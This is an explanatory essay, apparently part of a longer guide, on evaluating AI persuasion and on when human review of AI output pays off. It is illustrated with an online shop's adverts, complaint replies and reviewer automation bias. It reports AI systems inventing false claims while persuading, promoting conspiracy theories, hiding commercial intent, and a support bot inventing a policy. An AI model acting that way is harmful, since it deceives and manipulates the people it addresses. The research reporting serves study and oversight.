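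The native speakers' audit in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* showed that a good result in one language is weak evidence of quality in neighbouring languages. The shop should therefore test each language separately and use software to check that each page is in the right language. It also needs someone who can read a sample in each language.

The 2025 language pairs include no translation into English, so these results don't cover the shop's German labels, although models probably write English at least as well as any other language. The washing instructions don't need a model, because there are only a few dozen of them. A translator can translate each one once, and software can copy the translations.

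## Persuasive text across model generations

Researchers judge persuasive text by its effect on readers, so a text can do very well in their experiments and still be false. A manager likewise judges an advertisement for a jumper mainly by whether readers buy the jumper. Unlike a translated care label, the advertisement has no original to check it against.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to read a persuasive text or talk to a persuader. The rest form a control group, which does something unrelated. Everybody then rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings:

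$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose both groups start at 45. The persuaded group ends at 52. The control group ends at 46, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. The effect is the persuaded group's seven-point change minus the control group's one-point change, or six percentage points. That average could mean that every reader moved six points, or that one reader in ten moved 60 points and the others didn't move.

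Researchers compare a model with people by adding a group that gets its arguments from a person. A cheaper method is to ask raters how persuasive a text seems, without testing whether it changes anyone's mind.

### Single messages

In 2024, Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* compared three generations of Claude. Each generation was more persuasive than the one before, and Claude 3 Opus's arguments did not differ statistically from human-written ones in persuasiveness. DailyAI reports that the 28 topics included some on which few people have settled views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, so readers were probably easier to persuade than they would be on taxes or immigration. Anthropic also had models grade the arguments, but their scores did not correlate well with human judgements, according to a passage quoted in *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*.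 LLM judges also failed at judging persuasiveness in tests by Omar and colleagues, so a shop can't rely on one to pick its best advertisement.

OpenAI compared its models' replies with human replies to the same posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Human evaluators scored the replies from 1 to 5. A model's percentile is the probability that a random reply from the model scores higher than a random human reply. GPT-3.5, from 2022, was at the 38th percentile, according to AiNews. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety report from early 2025, put GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles. The evaluators had not posted the opinions themselves, so the scores measure how persuasive the replies looked to third parties.

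Changes in readers' attitudes give a less dramatic picture. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US policy issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 people. The average effect depended on the model's size, $N$, in billions of parameters:

$$\text{effect} = 5.77 + 1.26\,\ln\frac{N}{37.9}.$$

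Making a model ten times as large adds 2.9 points of persuasiveness, so each point requires a model about 2.2 times as large. A company would probably gain even less from a larger model today, because the largest models already had perfect scores for writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. The smaller models were less reliable at these basics, and once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer made a significant difference. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

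The published version of the study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, lists emails, advertisements and social media posts as examples of such messages. Most of the shop's marketing takes these forms, so the shop might not sell many more jumpers by using a much larger model.

### Conversations

Models are more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

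| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the newer version's gain in persuasiveness probably comes from the later stages of training. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the draft reply it predicted would change the person's mind most. With this model choosing its replies, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

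*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This partly conflicts with the much larger UK experiment, which is better evidence on conversation, but the two roughly agree that tailoring adds little. In a 900-person experiment described in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. That seems to show that tailoring matters more, but the comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

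### Models against people who are paid to persuade

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the results of comparing language models with human persuaders vary widely, largely because of context. One weakness of many early comparisons is that the human persuaders had little reason to try hard.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was promoting, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person.

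| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers got 70.2% right without a persuader. Claude raised that score more than human persuaders did when it told the truth and lowered it more when it didn't. Its advantage over human persuaders shrank by about a point with each question. After quiz takers confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Overall, a second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people.

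Newer models have beaten stronger human persuaders. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 66% of its attempts, compared with 45% for human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 against four groups of people, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best persuaders in three of those groups.

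| Human persuaders | Their effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. Another eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place, did not improve their results significantly. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their advantage over the coached debaters.

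The slower models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. A short advertisement has no room for 37 claims, so these results give the shop little reason to expect a model's advertisement to outsell a good copywriter's. A sales chatbot, however, might well outperform an employee typing replies.

### Whether the effects last

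People who change a survey answer may forget the argument a week later. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after their conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

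How much this matters depends on how soon the reader acts. A campaign that persuades someone ten months before an election has probably wasted most of its effort, but a customer can buy a jumper within minutes. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave 21 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 and 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser. The charity keeps that money, even though neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

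A change in attitude is also a poor guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Conversations with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effect on support for the petition was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the effect on signing. With so few combinations, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. The shop should therefore judge its advertisements by sales rather than survey responses.

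Participants in all these experiments were paid. In the main 2026 experiments, the median discussion lasted 14 minutes. Few customers would discuss a jumper with a chatbot for that long, so effects in ordinary use are probably smaller.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found 81% accurate. Changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. In the average setup, they made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

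The falsehoods don't seem to make models more persuasive. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Training models on successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy probably arises because a model that makes more claims also makes more mistakes. If so, a company can reduce the mistakes without losing much persuasiveness.

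In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for or against it.

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Persuade, using only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

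Nearly all the theories were false, so telling the model to be accurate reduced its persuasive effect by about two-thirds when it argued for them, but only slightly when it argued for the truth. A shop selling a good jumper would therefore lose little by giving the same instruction.

Recent models differ more in honesty than in persuasiveness. Costello and colleagues told four of them to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence.

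| Model | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theories instead. Among the three models that did, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief in the theories the most.

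Developers' safety reports now cover some of this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes how the company tests its models for it. Yet *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to argue for harms such as torture and human trafficking, whereas GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. The tests the shop repeats after changing its model should therefore cover accuracy as well as sales.

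Readers are unlikely to catch the errors. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Software can compare each claim in an advertisement with the supplier's data sheet, but it won't catch a text that misleads with true statements. If a jumper is 2% cashmere, "made with cashmere" is true, but customers will expect something softer than they get. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories even in conversations where most of its claims were accurate. To catch this kind of misleading text, a person has to read the whole thing and consider what a customer would conclude from it. One employee can do this for a newsletter before it goes to 50,000 customers, but a sales chatbot writes something new for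 each customer, so the shop has to limit what the chatbot may claim or read the conversations.

### Advertising, politics and health

An online shop can measure an advertisement's effect after releasing it. Suppose it sends an employee's email to 5,000 randomly chosen customers, leading to 100 sales, and a model's email to another 5,000, leading to 130. If the emails were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 20, so the model's email is probably better at selling. But if the model's email says that a hand-wash jumper is machine-washable, some of the 30 extra sales may be due to that error, and the test counts them as successes.

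An experiment with e-books shows how far a seller's success can diverge from the buyer's interest. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so there was no reason to expect these to suit readers better than the rest.

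| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| By the same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% |

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias. People in this group were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so most had no obvious regrets. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. A seller who looked only at the 61.2% would miss both results. The shop should compare returns and complaints as well as sales, and check product facts before sending anything.

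False claims in political and health messages can harm people who never read them. Someone who skips a vaccination because of a false claim in a leaflet may infect others, and a false claim about a candidate can affect who wins an election. The sender can't count these harms directly, and their severity is a reason for human review even if false claims are rare.

In the experiment with four models, promoting a conspiracy theory raised the share of participants willing to post in its favour by less than nine points, even with the most effective model, and that increase could have been due to chance. Arguing against a theory reduced the share by about 24 points. In an earlier experiment with a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, participants who heard a correction straight after the misleading conversation then believed the theory less than they had at the start.

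But the researchers knew whom they had misled and could correct the claims within minutes. A health agency that has distributed 100,000 leaflets usually can't find the people who read them, so a person should check the leaflet before it goes out, even if it did well in a persuasion test. EU rules may also require disclosure that a text on public matters was written by AI. Skipping review is easier to justify for routine product advertising, if the shop restricts the model to facts from the data sheet and has already tested whether its texts mislead customers as well as whether they sell.

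## When review costs more than the errors it prevents

Every reply to a complaint needs its own check, unlike a newsletter, which needs only one check for all its readers. Some mistakes in these replies cost less to fix afterwards than to look for beforehand, so the shop needs a way to tell when a check is worth the cost.

### The rule for one output

Suppose a customer wants compensation for a coat that arrived damaged, and a model drafts the shop's reply. Let $q$ be the probability that the draft is correct and $L$ the shop's loss from sending a wrong reply. Reviewing the draft costs $c$, and a reviewed reply still has a probability $r$ of being wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) compares the expected cost of sending the draft unreviewed with that of reviewing it first. The paper is theoretical and deals with software that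 reads invoices and bank statements, but the derivation applies to any output.

Releasing the draft unread costs $(1-q)L$ on average. Reviewing it costs $c + rL$. Review is therefore cheaper when

$$c + rL < (1-q)L,$$

and dividing by $L$ and rearranging gives

$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose a check takes five and a half minutes, which costs the shop about $2 in wages, and 2% of reviewed replies are still wrong. If a wrong reply costs $200, the cut-off for releasing a draft without review is 1 − 0.02 − 2/200, or 0.97. If it costs $20, the cut-off is 1 − 0.02 − 2/20, or 0.88. The shop should therefore review a draft that is 93% likely to be correct when an error costs $200, but release it without review when an error costs $20.

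Reviewing 100 such replies costs the shop $200. If each reply is 97% likely to be correct, about three are wrong, and review reduces that to two. The shop has then spent $200 to prevent one error that would have cost $200. If each reply is 88% likely to be correct, about 12 are wrong and review prevents ten of those errors, so it breaks even when each error costs $20.

If a wrong reply costs less than about $2.04, the cut-off falls below zero, and review doesn't pay however bad the draft is.

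A manager who can't put a price on an error can turn the rule round and ask how expensive an error would have to be:

$$L^* = \frac{c}{1-q-r}.$$

For the shop's ordinary emails, a one-minute check costs 36 cents. If 97% of drafts are correct and 1% of reviewed replies are still wrong, $L^*$ is $18. The manager then only has to judge whether a typical wrong reply costs more or less than that. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends reporting this "break-even defect cost" because people who disagree about the stakes can all use it.

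### What the rule assumes

The rule treats $r$ as fixed, but $r$ will usually fall as the drafts improve, since there are fewer errors to miss. If 1% of drafts and 2% of reviewed replies were wrong, review would double the number of errors. That could happen if employees "corrected" figures that were already right, and Lonkar lists such mistakes among the things the simple model leaves out.

A more natural assumption is that reviewers catch a share $k$ of the wrong drafts and spoil none of the correct ones. Then $r = (1-k)(1-q)$, and the rule becomes

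$$q < 1 - \frac{c}{kL}.$$

If an error loses $200 and a check costs $2, a reviewer who catches a third of the errors is worth using on drafts with less than a 0.97 probability of being correct, the same cut-off as before. For a reviewer who catches 90%, the cut-off rises to 0.989. The shop therefore has to find out what share of errors its own reviewers catch.

The rule also assumes that the shop knows $q$, but a test only estimates the average across drafts, and a single draft may differ from that average. Nine of the 300 replies in the shop's test were wrong, which puts $q$ at 0.97, but the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. If an error costs $200, the shop can't tell from the test whether to review. The uncertainty doesn't matter if an error costs $20, because review then saves money only when at least 12% of drafts are wrong.

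If $n$ independent outputs are all correct, the shop can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. It would need 24 correct replies in a row to show that fewer than 12% are wrong, and 99 to show that fewer than 3% are. Lonkar calculates that it would need about 2,995 to get below 0.1%. These numbers are too low if the outputs resemble each other, as invoices from a single supplier do. For example, 99 correct replies about late parcels are little evidence that replies about damaged coats will be correct.

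Errors that occur in clusters cause a second problem. Expected losses add up whether or not the errors are independent, so the rule still gives the right average. But if the shop changes its returns policy and the model keeps quoting the old one, hundreds of wrong replies go out in the same week. The loss per error may also rise, because 400 wrong refunds may lead to a newspaper story rather than just apologies.

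Finally, the rule requires the loss from an error to be expressed in money. Lonkar advises doing this only where evidence supports the figure, and otherwise sorting errors by severity and reporting how often each kind occurs. The shop could then set an error tolerance for each kind, such as one wrong refund amount in 1,000 replies. Lonkar also proves that a weighted average can't replace these separate limits, since a system can have a high overall score while getting one critical item wrong every time.

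### Rare, very large losses

$L$ is an average over all the errors the model might make, and a few very expensive ones can account for most of it. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong replies cost the shop $20 each, but the hundredth costs $20,000 because it tells a parent that a recalled car seat is safe. The average loss is then $219.80, and $200 of that comes from the rare error. With $c$ and $r$ as before, the cut-off rises from 0.88 to 0.97.

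The shop could easily miss this. If 95% of drafts are correct, the expensive error occurs once in 2,000 replies, and a test of 300 replies has an 86% chance of containing no such error. The manager would then set $L$ at $20 and release everything, expecting errors to cost $1 per reply. They would actually cost about $11 per reply, compared with $6.40 per reply for reviewing everything.

Review helps here only if the reviewers catch the expensive errors. If they notice wrong delivery dates but have never heard of the recall, each $2 review prevents only about 60 cents of losses. The shop should therefore track how much money the missed errors lose, as well as how many there are. For the car seats, showing a list of recalled products next to the draft would probably help more than adding a second reader.

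In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to grade the GPT-5 deliverables that earlier graders had judged worse than a human expert's. They rated about 3% of these failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the share may differ for current models, but a firm that hasn't measured its own share has little reason to assume it is zero.

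### How long to check

A reviewer can skim a reply in ten seconds or spend half an hour on it, but this section has so far assumed that the reviewer either reads a draft at a fixed cost or doesn't read it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the choice of how thoroughly to check, with a cost that rises with depth. A first look catches obvious errors, while deeper checks require redoing calculations, consulting outside sources or asking a specialist.

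Lijo works out how long a sensible reviewer would keep going. Let $p$ be the probability that a draft contains an error and $\kappa$ the average number of minutes it takes to find one that is there. An error costs $F$ minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and $D$ minutes to deal with later if not. Each further minute finds about $1/\kappa$ of the remaining errors and saves $D-F$ minutes for each, so checking pays until the share of drafts with an undetected error falls to

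$$p^* = \frac{\kappa}{D-F}.$$

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to fix and 600 to sort out later, so $p^*$ is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the model gets 10% of drafts wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If it gets 2% wrong, about four minutes are enough. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished work is still wrong.

A better model therefore speeds up reviewed work without making it more accurate, until the model's own error rate falls below 0.85% and reviewers stop checking. A manager who buys a better model to reduce complaints may get only shorter reviews. To reduce errors, the shop has to make them easier to find, for example by putting the order record beside the draft, or give its reviewers a reason to take errors more seriously.

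Underestimating the model's error rate does more harm than overestimating it. If more than 8.5% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer believes the error rate is a tenth of what it is, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times what it is wastes only about seven minutes. The overconfident reviewer would still look more productive on a timesheet, which records the time spent on review but not the losses from missed errors.

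Lijo tested part of this with a language model that reviewed short financial briefs written by another model. When given the true error rate, the reviewer switched abruptly between checking everything and checking almost nothing near its break-even point. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The reviewer was a single model with explicit costs in its instructions, so the result is better evidence for the arithmetic than for how employees would behave.

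### Checking a day's work

A check on one of the shop's emails takes a sixth as long as writing it. For longer work, the check itself can be expensive. The experts in GDPval needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, worth $361 in wages, and 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess a model's attempt at it. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate how long the work would take if an expert let the model try once, assessed the result and did the whole task by hand if the result wasn't good enough:

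$$E[T] = M + R + (1-w)H.$$

Here $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the expert's review time, $H$ is the time the expert needs to do the task, and $w$ is the share of attempts in which the model's work is better than the expert's. The cost formula is the same, with money in place of time.

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time. Review takes the expert 109 minutes, and doing the task by hand when the output fails takes another 404. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. The last column below assumes that the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one passes, which takes $(M+R)/w$ minutes on average, where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the review time and $w$ is the win rate.

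| Model | Win rate | Speed-up with no review | Try once, then redo | Retry until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With GPT-4o, the expert would have been quicker working alone. The "try once" arrangement saves time only if the win rate $w$ exceeds $(M+R)/H$, which is about 28% for a model as slow as GPT-5. As Lijo points out, even if every GPT-5 deliverable passed, the expert would still spend 109 minutes assessing each one, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 3.6. At the 60% win rate that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached by February 2026, the same review and working times would give a speed-up of nearly 1.5.

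The formula understates the savings from using the model because it assumes the expert starts again whenever the model's work fails to beat a professional's, even if that work was usable or needed only a small correction. It also assumes the expert never passes a bad deliverable, which overstates the savings. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

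That omission matters most to a firm that wants to drop the review. With one GPT-5 attempt, review and redoing bring the average cost to about $307 per task. Releasing the attempt unread costs less than a dollar, plus whatever the failures cost. If we count the 61% of attempts that didn't win as failures, releasing every attempt unread is cheaper as long as a failure costs less than about $500 on average. Many of these failures may cost little, because the deliverables were good enough to use. But if 3% of failures are catastrophic and each catastrophe costs $17,000, the average reaches about $500 even if the other failures cost nothing.

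Ahuja draws a similar conclusion from document work at financial firms. A tool that copies fields out of a contract is worth using even if a person reviews everything, because checking the fields is quicker than copying them. Full review makes a tool not worth using when checking its output takes nearly as much thought as making the decision.

### Checking only the end of a workflow

A firm can also save on review by checking less often within a piece of work, as in the chains that Demirer and colleagues describe, where a person checks only the last of several AI steps. If one attempt at the last step takes $t$ minutes to prompt and check, and the steps succeed independently with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_n$, a worker who repeats the chain until it succeeds spends on average

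$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}.$$

A longer chain still needs only one check, so it can be worth giving the AI a step that a person does better. The October 2026 version of the paper has a three-step example, which we could imagine as the shop's handling of a disputed order. The times are in minutes.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with check | AI success rate | Cheapest on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
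| Collect the order history | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| Decide what the shop owes | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| Write the reply | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

If the shop chooses the fastest method for each step separately, the work takes 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three steps and an employee checks only the reply, each attempt takes 4 minutes and about one in four succeeds (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.257), so the work takes an average of 4 ÷ 0.257, or 15.6 minutes.

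The AI gets the second step wrong 70% of the time, yet nobody checks that step. The firm includes it in the AI's chain because giving it to a person would split the chain in two, and the slow first step would then need its own check. A firm may leave a step unchecked only because it expects to catch the failure later, so the lack of a check doesn't show that the AI does the step well.

The result therefore depends on the final check. The example assumes that the employee can find a mistake in any of the three steps by spending four minutes on the reply, but finding one may require looking up the order again. If a reliable check took more than about nine minutes, the chain would take longer than handling each step separately. Demirer and colleagues argue that even when longer chains take longer to check, chaining is still worthwhile as long as the extra checking time is less than the time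 the added step would take on its own.

The order of the steps matters too. In a second example, a workflow has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't.

| Kind of step | By hand | One AI attempt, with check | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier for AI | 8 | 6 | 70% |
| Harder for AI | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |

Even an easier step takes 6 ÷ 0.7, or 8.6 minutes, when AI does it on its own, so a person should do it. If the easier and harder steps alternate, no chain is worth forming and a person does all the work in 28 minutes. If the two easier steps are consecutive, AI can do both with one check in 6 ÷ 0.49, or 12.2 minutes, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. A firm that counts the steps AI could do but ignores their order would expect the same saving from both workflows.

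Demirer and colleagues tested whether people's use of AI fits this pattern. They combined Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings with Anthropic's records of which tasks people do with Claude. For occupations in the O*NET database, they used GPT-5-mini to generate a plausible order of the steps. For 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, they took the order from a catalogue that practitioners had compiled.

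The first test was whether AI steps occur in runs. Runs averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than in random rearrangements of the same steps, but most runs were a single step. Next, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. After they controlled for the type of occupation or task, an AI step immediately before or after a task raised the chance that people used AI for it by four to six percentage points. AI steps two places away made no clear difference.

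The third test was whether people use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. In the business processes, a one-standard-deviation increase in scatter was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. In the occupations, the association was close to zero and not statistically significant. The researchers think this is because a language model had to guess the order of the occupations' tasks. That is reasonable, although their matching of the business processes to O*NET tasks was also imperfect. They describe all three results as associations, not causal effects.

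Like other figures from Anthropic's usage records, these results provide little information about review, and the researchers also count automated and augmented steps together. The results suggest that people use AI for neighbouring steps, which fits the theory, but people might do that simply because staying in the same chat is convenient.

The theory assumes that a person catches every failure at the end of the chain, so it explains unchecked steps but not unchecked replies. To cover replies that the shop sends unread, we have to add the loss from a wrong reply. In the three-step example, sending the first attempt unread saves about 15.6 minutes of work, but the reply is wrong 74% of the time. If we ignore the time it takes to write the prompt, sending the reply unread is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong reply is worth less than 21 minutes of an employee's time.

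### When somebody else bears the loss

These calculations give the right answer only if the firm counts the whole loss, and it may have no reason to. Suppose an error costs $200, of which the firm pays $20 and its customers pay the rest. The firm will use $20 in the rule and review only drafts that are less than 88% likely to be correct. If it used the full $200, the cut-off would be 97%.

With the earlier figures ($c$ of $2 and $r$ of 0.02), a draft that is 93% likely to be correct has the following expected costs.

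| | Release unread | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm | $1.40 | $2.40 |
| Cost to others | $12.60 | $3.60 |
| Total | $14.00 | $6.00 |

The firm saves a dollar by skipping the review, but everyone else loses nine dollars. A manager who correctly calculates only the firm's own costs will still choose to skip it.

In Catalini and colleagues' model of the economy, a firm has a verification budget, which is the most it is willing to pay to check a piece of work. The budget depends on how much of the harm from errors the firm expects to pay for, and it shrinks towards zero if the firm bears almost none of the loss. Tasks that are cheap to automate but cost more than this budget to check fall into the model's "Runaway Risk Zone", where the firm's best choice is to release the output unchecked.

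They expect the problem to be worst where mistakes take a long time to appear. In their model, the cost of checking equals an expert's wage multiplied by the time until an error would show, divided by the expert's experience. The delay counts because somebody has to answer for the work until then, even if reading it takes only an hour. More experienced experts judge faster, but if their pay rises faster than their experience, each check still costs more. At the shop, this applies far more to a car seat's weight limit than to a jumper's colour, because customers soon notice a wrong colour and return the jumper at the shop's expense.

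Competition can lead firms to check less work than would be best for everyone. Catalini and colleagues argue that if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they won't pay extra for it, and the cheaper unchecked work will displace it. Checking also produces tools and knowledge that competitors can use for free, which further weakens each firm's incentive to check.

Reputational damage, however, can make a firm bear part of the loss from its errors. Cursor reportedly lost subscribers over the login policy its support bot invented. Catalini and colleagues include reputational penalties in a firm's losses from errors, but they have no data on how large these penalties are or how often firms release work they know they should check. They also only sketch the liability part of their model.

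Interests can also diverge inside a firm. If the shop pays an employee by the number of replies handled, the employee loses money on every careful check, while the shop pays for the errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* therefore treats the worker's interests separately from the institution's. Even if the shop has set the right cut-off for review, the employee may still approve replies after four seconds.

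Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability, warranties and compulsory insurance, which make the firm pay for more of the harm and so give it a reason to check. The firm may not need to bear the whole loss. In the example above, it would start to review drafts that are 93% likely to be correct once its share of the $200 rose above $40. But liability can only work this way if somebody can trace the harm to the firm's output, and tracing is hardest for the delayed errors that worry Catalini and colleagues most.

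## How many errors human reviewers catch

A firm that must pay for its errors has a reason to check its work, but checking prevents only the errors that the reviewer notices. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on $k$, the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch. In experiments, people have corrected from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths of a machine's errors. Much of the difference seems to come from what they know besides the machine's answer.

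### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and disregard evidence against it. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

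Only three of the six recommendations shown to the altered group were wrong, so the group's average understates the problem. If these physicians did as well as the others on the three cases with correct recommendations, they were right on only about 62% of the three with wrong ones.

Experience reduces reviewers' bias toward accepting a model's suggestions, but doesn't remove it. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. A shop's employees might come to trust a model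 in the same way if its first few hundred replies are correct.

People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem for a firm that sends only its doubtful outputs to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but made no significant difference on the 76 it got wrong.

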